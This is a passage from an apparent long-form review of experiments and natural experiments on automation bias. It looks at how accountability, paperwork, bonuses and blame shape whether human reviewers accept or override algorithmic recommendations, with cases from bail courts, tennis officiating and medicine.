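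Professionals responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar traps, and the accountability they assigned made no significant difference to performance. Pilots already answer for their passengers every working day, so a researcher's instruction may have added little. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But the researchers did not randomly assign that feeling, and careful pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments without one causing the other.

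Two smaller studies weakly support the findings from the work with students. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a simulated combat task in which 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more mistakes, except among students who were accountable. The study had two levels of reliability and two of accountability, so each group had only about 13 people.

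Wilkins pointed out that in the earlier experiments the researcher posed as an authority figure and stayed in the room, which supervisors seldom do. He had 40 people play a computer game alongside an automated partner with no such figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and he told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, including the player's score, but not in how ready people said they were to justify their decisions. The comparison also can't separate the effect of expecting to be questioned from the effect of feeling watched, because people who believed that nobody was recording the game had no reason for either.

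Telling people that they are responsible may do nothing. In *Check the box!*, participants chose job applicants with the help of a dashboard. Some read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and a comparison group read only general information. The warning about errors led people to check more, and people who checked more chose better applicants. The reminder of responsibility had no such effect. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is a readiness to explain oneself to somebody, and this may explain the result. A clause in the caseworker's job description that makes him "responsible for the final decision" looks much more like the reminder than like the interview.

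### When accountability improves thinking

Psychologists had studied accountability between people for years before they applied it to automation. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed that research to examine when accountability reduces errors of judgement, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. According to Wilkins's summary of the review, accountability usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know what their audience thought. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added two conditions, that people respect the audience and that they feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. He also said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

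*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) explains the reasoning behind these conditions and reports an experiment that tested three predictions. People who know their audience's opinion, and have not committed themselves, will move towards it because that takes the least effort. If they don't know the audience's opinion, they will consider the question from several sides and look for weaknesses in their own view before others find them. If they have already taken a position, they will spend their effort defending it. Tetlock calls the self-scrutiny in the second case "preemptive self-criticism", and stresses that people must learn they are accountable before they see the evidence.

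The caseworker's rule meets the condition about timing, since he knows in advance that an override will need written reasons. But it fails the condition about the audience, because he can guess which decision will look normal to his supervisor. His agency bought the software, and she will see its recommendation on the file. He can also avoid her questions by agreeing with the recommendation. His easiest course is to adopt the view he attributes to her, and the rule doesn't reward him for examining it. If he does override, he writes his reasons after he has committed himself, when he is under pressure to defend the decision rather than reconsider it.

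Wilkins objects that an audience with unknown views is rare outside laboratories, because most people know their managers. That's a fair point about supervisors, but the condition requires only that the audience's opinion of the case be unknown. A caseworker may know which manager will question him but not what she thinks of a particular file, provided she doesn't treat the software's answer as her own.

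Accountability can also do harm when it does make people think harder. Tetlock and Mellers list experiments with good and bad results in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on managing intelligence analysts. In some experiments, accountable people estimated probabilities better and took more notice of evidence against their own view. In others, they paid too much attention to details of little relevance, avoided risk, or kept putting resources into a failing course of action. For example, a reviewer preparing for questions about a payroll match might collect ten more facts about the claimant when the only useful one is her address.

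### Accountability for the method or the result

A supervisor can hold reviewers accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for whether it turned out right (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review of the psychological experiments, reports that the literature emphasises the benefits of process accountability, and points out its blind spots. Tetlock and Mellers describe the dispute over which approach to use in more detail.

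The first argument for judging people by their process is that results depend partly on luck. Analysts who must answer for events outside their control may copy the consensus, on the theory that their employer can't dismiss everybody. A reviewer can do this especially easily, because the automated system's recommendation is already on the screen. Analysts who have already made a bad forecast may defend it more and more stubbornly. People also manipulate the results they are judged by. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers shifted shipment dates and paid in advance for services to keep the increases steady, which harmed the company as a whole.

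The opposing case is that people can fake a process too. Analysts may focus on persuading their superiors that their work is rigorous, and reviewers who share the same outlook may approve one another's drafts. Tetlock and Mellers also argue that outcome accountability can protect people who disagree. Colleagues may call a dissenter's methods deficient when she takes an unpopular position, but a record of results can later show that she was right and earn her credit. This matters for overrides because they usually look like departures from procedure at the time. An agency that never checks results cannot credit a reviewer for a good one.

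An organisation can combine outcome and process accountability. Some financial firms reward traders for being right only if they stay within set risk limits, so a trader who makes a fortune by breaking the limits can still lose his job. Tetlock and Mellers don't conclude that either kind of accountability is better, and recommend that agencies test any new accountability system in controlled trials before adopting it.

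In the cockpit experiments, people who answered for their accuracy made fewer errors. That does not settle whether people should answer for their outcomes or their method, because anyone who read the gauges correctly got the right answer, and luck played little part. The dispute over the woman's wages is similar, since the payroll file contains the answer. A bail decision is different, because a judge can weigh everything sensibly and still release somebody who commits a crime. The cockpit result may therefore apply much better to the benefits office than to the court.

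### A little extra work

The caseworker's agency makes an override more laborious as well as more visible. *Bias in the Loop*, a paper in the Harvard Data Science Review, reports an experiment that tests the effect of the extra work alone. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and asked them to verify figures that an AI system had extracted. Participants could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Some also had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one.

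People who had to type the correction made fewer corrections overall and accepted wrong figures more often. Nobody threatened them with an audit or a reprimand, so fear of blame is an unlikely explanation. The paperwork version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this pattern. The experiment also suggests that even a small burden can have this effect, since copying a number from a table is much easier than writing a justification.

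When participants had to supply the right figure to object, they accepted more wrong figures, so the requirement discouraged sound objections. It could also discourage careless ones, and some of the lost corrections may have been careless. An agency might defend the requirement by arguing that a reviewer who can't supply the right figure shouldn't claim that the system's figure is wrong. It may be easier to let one person flag an error and have someone else correct it.

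The experiment also showed some participants only correct figures in the first three tables and others only errors, to test whether an early impression of the AI would last. Some participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy. Neither change made a meaningful difference. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic factor. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors, and people who favoured automation accepted more of them. An agency could conclude that it should choose reviewers as carefully as it designs the form, although sceptics might do worse with a system that is nearly always right.

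### Bonuses for checking

It's surprising that a bonus for accuracy had no effect, because careless checking is usually explained by a lack of incentive. Another set of three experiments, with one addition, found a large effect. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, describes these experiments, which come from *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's judgement as one's own without scrutiny.

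Shaw and Nave gave participants logic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They let some participants consult a chatbot that they had secretly set to give confident wrong answers to certain puzzles. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot were right about 46 per cent of the time. People with access were right 71 per cent of the time when the chatbot was correct and about 31 per cent when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed its wrong answers about four times in five.

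In the third experiment, with 450 participants, half received a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the faulty advice, compared with 20 per cent in the other half. Shaw and Nave gave the bonus and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The feedback seems more likely, because a bonus alone had little effect in *Bias in the Loop* and a warning about errors increased checking in *Check the box!*. People who have just learned that the chatbot's advice was wrong also have a reason to doubt its next answer. But the studies used quite different tasks, and only an experiment that tested the bonus and the feedback separately would settle the question.

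If feedback is the cause, many offices would struggle to reproduce the result, because they learn late or never whether a decision was right. The 42 per cent figure also covers only faulty advice, and it would be less impressive if the same people had begun to reject sound advice at the same rate.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the effort that McLaughlin and Spiess leave out. In their model a reviewer sees the software's answer and decides whether to accept it or work out the case for himself. Let s be the chance that the software is right and r the chance that he will be right if he does the work. A right answer earns him γ, a wrong one costs him β, and working the case out costs him λ in time and concentration. Accepting brings an expected sγ − (1 − s)β. Doing the work brings rγ − (1 − r)β − λ. He therefore accepts when

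s ≥ r − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and loses 0.2 for the effort of working out the answer himself. If he would be right 80 per cent of the time, he accepts the answer of any software that is right at least 70 per cent of the time. He has judged both accuracies correctly and is acting rationally, but when the software's accuracy is between 70 and 80 per cent, the organisation gets a worse decision than he could have made. Larger rewards and penalties narrow this range but never eliminate it as long as the work takes him any effort.

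Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus θ for a correct answer that the reviewer worked out himself. The condition becomes

s ≥ r + (θr − λ) / (γ + β),

and the distortion disappears when θ = λ / r. In the example that is 0.25. Harder cases need a larger bonus, both because they take more work and because the reviewer is less likely to earn it.

The model leaves out unequal scrutiny. Suppose that an override also requires paperwork with a burden of d, and that the reviewer expects to disagree with the software in a share q of the cases he works out. If he always files an override when he disagrees, his expected burden from working out a case is λ + dq. With d = 1 and q = 0.3, he accepts the answers of software that is right only 55 per cent of the time. The paperwork discourages him from opening the file, because he may find something that makes more work for him. This example is not a result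 from the paper, but it shows why an agency might see fewer overrides even if no reviewer knowingly approves a mistake.

To test the bonus, Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people online and gave each of them five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs. The software suggested a label and showed its confidence. Participants could accept the label or choose to classify the picture themselves, in which case the label vanished and they picked from 16 categories. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 3 more if they had classified the picture themselves. A third earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus 6 more if they had classified the picture themselves and the software's confidence was low. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

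| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus where the software was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software usually better: accepted its label | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Software usually better: correct | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People usually better: accepted its label | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| People usually better: correct | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| All pictures: correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

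Both bonuses made people much less willing to accept the label with a click, but only the targeted bonus improved accuracy on the pictures that people usually classified better. Participants with the targeted bonus, however, reported a heavier mental load and finished about 24 pictures, compared with 25 for those without a bonus and 27 for those with a bonus on every picture.

The first two rows show that where the software was usually better, people accepted its label far less often and yet became more accurate. This is partly because many of them chose to classify the picture themselves and then gave the software's label anyway, which earned the bonus. Holstein and colleagues put the rate of this behaviour at 45 per cent with the bonus on every picture, 32 per cent with the targeted bonus and 17 per cent with none. Some of these matches must be honest, because a person who classifies a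 picture of a dog unaided will often give the same label as the software. But participants wrote that they chose to classify pictures themselves for the money. An office that paid its caseworkers for "independent" decisions could expect the same behaviour, and its records would overstate how independent those decisions were.

The overall gain in accuracy is less certain than the paper suggests. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would ordinarily give a t-value of about 0.5, which is far from significant, but the paper reports 5.04. The discrepancy probably comes from the weighting, which gives more influence to participants who finished more pictures and seems to treat the sample as larger than it was. The fall in acceptance is large enough to remain credible despite this problem.

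### More overrides, worse decisions

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that overrides can reflect poor judgement, which people who worry about automation bias can easily forget. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying used cars to judge whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high. Three independent experts had already decided the right answers. An AI system gave a verdict based on the photographs and technical details, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right in exactly three quarters of them. The figures below are shares of all decisions.

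| | Participant followed the advice | Participant overrode it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right (75%) | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Advice was wrong (25%) | 15.3% | 9.7% |

Participants overrode the system in 30.5 per cent of decisions, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They were correct 63.9 per cent of the time, but would have been correct 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every answer the system gave.

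The participants had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, since they overrode 39 per cent of the wrong advice and 28 per cent of the right advice. Somebody who overrode equally often at random would have been correct only about 60 per cent of the time. But right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, and their ability was too slight to make up for that. An override improves accuracy only if the system is more likely than not to be wrong in that case, and the system was wrong in about 32 per cent of the cases these participants overrode.

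This comparison treats the two kinds of mistake as equally serious. For every hundred decisions, the participants' overrides removed 9.7 missed errors and added 20.8 new mistakes. If a missed error did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a needless override, the overrides would have prevented more harm than they caused. A missed error in the price of a car doesn't do that much more harm, but one that wrongly stops a person's rent money might.

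Mishra and colleagues also tried to improve people's choices. Some participants saw what the system had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. Accuracy rose from 61.8 per cent with only the overall advice to 66.9 per cent with everything, while the override rate fell from about 35 to 26 per cent. Participants who saw everything rejected a smaller share of the wrong advice, 35 per cent instead of 44, so they were no better at spotting mistakes. Their accuracy rose because they agreed with the system more often and it was usually right.

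People followed the overall advice more when the separate verdicts based on the photographs and the details agreed, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged the listings so that the advice was no more reliable in those cases. When the verdicts conflicted, people did not use this as a warning.

Tetlock and Mellers explain the distinction with signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before they act. Two analysts may be equally good at recognising a secret weapons programme, while one raises the alarm on much weaker evidence. Pressure on them may change only how readily they raise it. The same applies to reviewers. If an agency relaxes its rules on overrides and the override rate doubles, its reviewers have become more willing to disagree. To find out whether they have also become better at telling right advice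 from wrong, the agency must count how often they reject each.

### How outsiders assign blame

The participants so far have all played the reviewer. Whether agreeing with the system is safer also depends on how others judge reviewers afterwards. Legal researchers have studied this by asking members of the public to act as jurors.

In an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer published in 2021, participants read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system, accepted or rejected it, and then harmed the patient. When the system recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if he had accepted the advice than if he had rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment gained no similar protection.

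In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan if an AI system had flagged it than if the system had missed it too. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions. The jurors' harsher judgment resembles the extra loss for a wrong override in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

These results partly support the reviewer who thinks that agreeing is safer, since neither study suggests that a doctor gains by rejecting advice that later proves right. But jurors could have a good reason for their severity other than a preference for agreement. A radiologist whose software flagged the abnormality had a warning that her colleague lacked, and ignoring a warning is arguably more careless than missing something unaided. It would be reasonable to blame her more than her colleague if the warning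 had come from a nurse.

Both studies also begin with a patient who came to harm. Correctly dismissing a false alarm gives no one a reason to sue, so the jurors never judged a radiologist who had done so. Jurors are also an unusual audience, because most reviewers answer to a supervisor who knows the software, has her own targets and may have approved its purchase.

People can also be blamed when they agree with an automated system. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility* (2022), a study of people who work with warning systems, concludes that outside observers such as managers may overestimate how much the user contributed to a result. They may then blame the user for a bad outcome even though the user was right to trust the system. The study also suggests that users of a very capable system may correctly sense that they add little, and interfere more than they should. It proposes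 showing users and their managers how much the user actually contributes to performance.

A reviewer who weighs her own position will therefore compare the blame she could face for agreeing with the system to the blame she could face for overriding it, and consider how likely each kind of mistake is to be discovered. The juror studies address only the amount of blame. The chance of discovery may well matter more to the caseworker, because his supervisor sees every override but few of the errors he misses.

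### What was at stake

The participants in these experiments risked very little. Shaw and Nave offered 20 cents. Participants in the photograph task could earn at most £1.80 from their answers, and those who judged cars received a fixed £2.50 for about 17 minutes. None of them had a supervisor whose opinion would affect their pay, and no claimant could lose her home because they were careless.

It is unclear which way the laboratory setting biases the results. Fear of blame should be stronger in a real job, so experiments probably understate its effect. Small inconveniences might matter less at work, because people have professional standards and know that a real person depends on the decision. They might also matter more, because a caseworker who closes forty files a day faces them thousands of times a year. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last,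 since most of the experiments are short. Someone who checks every gauge during an hour in front of a researcher may stop doing so by her second month on the job.

Errors are also unusually common in some of these tasks. The car-pricing system was wrong once in four cases, and the experimenters planted the chatbot's errors. Reviewers of a good system may go weeks without seeing a serious mistake, and by then they have approved hundreds of sound recommendations and expect the next one to be sound too.

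None of these experiments included the most direct test of unequal scrutiny, which would randomly assign reviewers to explain every override, every ratification, both, or neither. With seeded errors in the queue, a researcher could then count how often each group rejected wrong advice and how often it rejected right advice. The cockpit studies compared accountability for everything with accountability for nothing, and *Bias in the Loop* made one choice take more work without holding anyone accountable for it.

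## Natural experiments and field trials

Courts and employers sometimes run a rough version of that missing experiment unintentionally. For example, a legislature may attach a recommendation to some cases and not others, or a sport may begin checking its officials' calls. Researchers can then compare decisions before and after the change, which economists call a natural experiment. The people making the decisions have real careers to protect, and in court cases their decisions affect real defendants. But nobody designed the change for research, so several things often change at once.

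### Release recommendations in Kentucky

Judges in Kentucky usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of an arrested person reaching jail, a court officer calls a judge, describes the person and the alleged offence, and gets a decision in a few minutes. In 2011 the officer also worked out a risk score from 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and having no verified local address added two. Scores from 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the score.

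From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the risk scoring stayed the same. A judge who still wanted to set money bail for a low-risk defendant had to give the officer a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this law to test two theories of how recommendations affect judges. If recommendations only give judges information, the law should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn who was at low or moderate risk. If recommendations also change the consequences judges face for a mistake, judges should have released more low- and moderate-risk people without bail and treated high-risk people as before.

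The second theory assumes that judges care about their reputations, which suffer more from bad releases than from needless detentions. A recommendation to release lets a judge share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. If sharing the blame halved the harm to her from a wrong release, from 4 to 2, the judge in the earlier court example would release people with up to a 33 per cent chance of a bad outcome instead of 20 per cent.

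In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the pressure comes instead from an extra penalty for a wrong override. In Kentucky, a wrong override would mean requiring money bail needlessly, a mistake that rarely comes to light, so fear of blame for overriding should have had little effect there. Albright's theory predicts a large effect because agreeing with the recommendation protects the judge even if disagreeing carries no risk.

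The law recommended release without money bail for far more defendants than judges had been releasing that way. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but before June 2011 judges had released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have covered scores below 4, whereas the legislature chose scores below 14.

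Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013. The same law required the police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she excluded those offences to avoid mistaking a change in the mix of cases for a change in judges' behaviour. She then compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones over time. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31 per cent, in low- and moderate-risk cases, with no similar rise in high-risk cases.

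### People on either side of the line

Judges may treat someone with a score of 2 differently from someone with a score of 20 for many reasons. Albright therefore also compared people close to the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation to release and a score of 14 did not. The risk level the judge heard also changed there, from "moderate" to "high", and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law too, so she measured the gap in how judges treated people on either side of the cut-off in each period and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one.

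The table gives these gaps in percentage points. It also includes the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation does not.

| Extra chance of release without money bail | Before the law | After the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just inside moderate risk, compared with high | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Just inside low risk, compared with moderate | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

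Judges released only 16 per cent of people with a score of 14 without money bail, so the difference of 6.2 percentage points in the first row is an increase of about 40 per cent. Part of this increase may come from another change in the law, which required officers to mention the risk level in the call. Officers had previously been free to leave it out, so some judges may have responded to the level because they were hearing it for the first time.

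The second row helps to estimate how often that happened. People on both sides of that line received the same recommendation, so the gap there reflects only the level. It was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges were already using the level in about 80 per cent of cases. Let R be the effect of the recommendation and L the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", both in percentage points. In the other 20 per cent of cases, the new law added both effects, so

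R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L.

Given the gap that existed before the law, L can be at most 6.5 / 0.80, or about 8.1. The recommendation therefore raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, which Albright reports as an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the cut-off.

This range is sensitive to the 80 per cent figure, which is based on less than three months of cases from before the law. If judges had been using the level in only half of cases, the same formula would put the bottom of the range at about zero. This makes it important that Albright also looked at people accused of minor offences who had none of the risk factors, about 7 per cent of all cases. Release without money bail rose by about 15 points in this group, from 66 per cent. A judge would have known that these people were low-risk without hearing the label, so new information is a poor explanation for the rise.

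### Was it blame?

Albright shows that the recommendation itself changed decisions, but she doesn't measure blame. The court records she uses include neither the telephone conversations nor the judges' reasons for following the recommendation. The evidence about blame is mostly anecdotal. She cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for his removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

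Other explanations fit the same numbers. Judges had to give a reason for requiring money bail but not for releasing a defendant, and *Bias in the Loop* found that even a small extra task discourages objections. Judges may also have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because they took it as a sign that the public wanted fewer people in jail. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright's view that some of the blame for a lenient decision may have shifted to the legislature. The latest abstract of Albright's paper makes the broader claim that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which could include inconvenience as well as blame.

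The effect also seems to have faded. According to The Intercept (2020), an earlier study of the Kentucky law by Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, found that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Judges could have blamed the legislature as easily in 2016 as in 2011, so shared blame doesn't explain the decline. Perhaps they learned that nobody challenged their reasons for overriding. Kentucky had also adopted a different risk tool in July 2013, just after Albright's data end.

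The law had an even smaller effect on how many defendants were released. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released, with or without bail, rose only from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Many of the people who benefited from the law would probably have paid bail and been released anyway.

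Albright compares her result with David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains migrants. The agency's software stopped recommending release, and release rates fell by half. Officers may have become less willing to release people once they could no longer point to a recommendation. But the agency changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so the officers may have been responding to new information. Hausman's result is as large as Albright's but is weaker evidence for the effect of recommendations alone.

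Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) also separated the effect of advice from that of information, using sentencing guidelines, which recommend a range of punishments for a given offence and record. The officials who worked out the recommended sentence sometimes made arithmetical errors. Judges gave longer sentences when the mistaken figure was too high and shorter ones when it was too low. The errors revealed nothing about the defendants, so the judges were at least partly following mistaken advice.

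Elections come closer to varying how much blame decision-makers face. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before a vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rates at which defendants offended or missed court changed little. Some of the shift may not have been deference to the algorithm, since judges who feared a scandal would have wanted to detain more people even without it.

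### Umpires who expect correction

It is hard to tell whether pressure improves court decisions, because nobody learns how a detained person would have behaved if released. In professional tennis, calls can be checked against Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras around the court that records where every ball lands, with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and a screen in the stadium then showed whether the officials had been right.

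Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied how the prospect of public correction by Hawk-Eye changed tennis officials' calls. The officials made their calls before seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so they couldn't copy it. The researchers compared 109 men's singles matches in which players could not challenge calls with 589 in which they could. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions in both groups, so the researchers could identify wrong calls that no player had challenged.

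The officials began to call more of the closest balls "in". The chance of a wrong "in" call rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent, for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and the chance of a wrong "out" call fell by 4.1 points for balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it. The table gives the figures for all balls within 100 millimetres of the line, before any corrections.

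| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Without challenges | With challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, officials called it "in" | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Ball was in, officials called it "out" | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 |

The evidence that officials became more accurate overall is weak. Their total error rate fell, but after Almog and colleagues adjusted for differences between matches, the fall was 1.1 percentage points and no longer statistically significant. On serves that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, the error rate rose by about 7 percentage points from 32 per cent.

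If the officials wrongly call a ball "in", the rally continues, and a correction normally settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and one of the players may well object. Almog and colleagues think officials moved towards wrongly calling balls "in" because that mistake was less troublesome to correct.

Players' challenges corrected about 34 per cent of wrong "in" calls but only 22 per cent of wrong "out" calls, so fear of being caught would have pushed officials towards wrong "out" calls. They made more wrong "in" calls instead, apparently because having those exposed was less unpleasant. A caseworker might likewise prefer a mistake that someone can fix quietly, even if it is more likely to come to light.

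Decisions within matches support the same conclusion. After Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call, officials became more likely to call later close balls "in", and after it overturned an "in" call, they became less likely to. The shift towards "in" was 11.5 points larger after an overturned "out" call than after one that was upheld on challenge. Officials seem to have changed their behaviour more in response to being wrong in public than to being checked.

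Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, so the two groups of matches may have differed in other ways. When Almog and colleagues used only tournaments that appeared in both groups, the shift was in the same direction but smaller, and it could have been due to chance. They also cite recent research on Major League Baseball's 2026 challenge system, which found that uneven pressure from challenges moved umpires' calls in a similar way.

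Tennis players can challenge "in" and "out" calls under the same rules. The balance of officials' mistakes still shifted, because correcting one kind of call caused more trouble than correcting the other. An agency that audited overrides and ratifications at the same rate could have the same problem if it corrected one kind of error quietly and held a disciplinary meeting over the other.

### Written reasons and a supervisor's approval

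Daniella Meeker and colleagues tested a rule much like the caseworker's in a randomised medical trial, published in *JAMA* in 2016. They wanted to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help, in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles. In some practices, a doctor who ordered an antibiotic for such a patient had to type a justification, which the software added to the patient's record. If the doctor typed nothing, the software added "no justification given".

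Over 18 months, prescribing for these infections fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent in practices with the justification rule. It also fell in the comparison practices, from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent, perhaps partly because their doctors knew about the study. The researchers attributed a reduction of about 7 percentage points to the rule. Monthly emails telling doctors whether they ranked among the best performers also reduced prescribing. A prompt that only suggested other treatments had no statistically clear effect, so the doctors responded more reliably when somebody might judge them than when they only received advice.

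The trial is good evidence that asking for written reasons on only one side changes what professionals do. It also shows that such a rule can be desirable, since this one discouraged a choice that was nearly always wrong, and a doctor with a sound reason could still type it in a sentence. The trial does not show how well the rule would work where the discouraged choice is often right. If one in ten of these patients had needed an antibiotic, a fall in prescribing to 5 per cent would have left some of those who needed one without treatment.

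Staff can still reject bad advice when they need a supervisor's approval to do so, although this is a heavier burden than having to type a sentence. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied calls about possible child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Software gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and a staff member decided whether to open an investigation. The highest scores triggered a recommendation to investigate, which staff could reject only with a supervisor's approval.

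For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed approval. They had often heard information from the caller that the software did not have, and they could look up the family's history themselves. The caseworker with the payroll file would have a similar advantage if he opened it.

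This result gives some reason to doubt the more pessimistic models, which might lead readers to expect staff to stop thinking once disagreeing takes more work. It doesn't show that the approval rule was harmless, because every worker faced the same rule and the researchers could not observe how many more wrong scores staff would have rejected without it. Child-welfare workers also know that a wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put an innocent family through an investigation, so they may be more willing than people in other jobs to do the extra work of disagreeing.

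### The case for watching overrides closely

The strongest evidence for scrutinising overrides also comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Each judge received a report with risk scores, a recommendation, and details that the algorithm did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release, 54 per cent of recommendations to detain, and 18 per cent overall.

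A judge may override an algorithm because she is more or less cautious than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are high-risk. Angelova and colleagues wanted to measure only the second kind of disagreement. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared her with an algorithm that released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Both released the same number of people, so the better predictor was the one whose released defendants offended or missed court less often.

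Angelova and colleagues couldn't observe the algorithm's result directly, because judges had jailed some of the people it would have released. But the court assigned cases more or less at random, so each judge handled a similar mix of defendants. If a judge had released everyone below a certain score, the data would have shown how that whole group behaved. Few judges came close to doing that, so the researchers plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct of the people they released, and extended the line to a release rate of 100 per cent. They repeated this for different scores until they had a comparison for every judge.

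Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, which shows that a person with software can sometimes outperform the software alone. The *Review of Economic Studies* published the paper in 2025, with the same main finding.

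The weaker judges seem to have misused the extra details they had. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict misconduct, and too little to more informative warnings. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, they attached more importance than the stronger judges to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, and less to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The weaker judges were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

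Research in other fields also suggests caution about overrides. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires. They also cite work by Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from a guideline on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. However, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their families follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

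Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. In slides for an earlier version of her paper, Albright reported that Kentucky judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The April 2025 version doesn't include this result, so it is only weak evidence. But an agency would have to examine its overrides to detect such a pattern.

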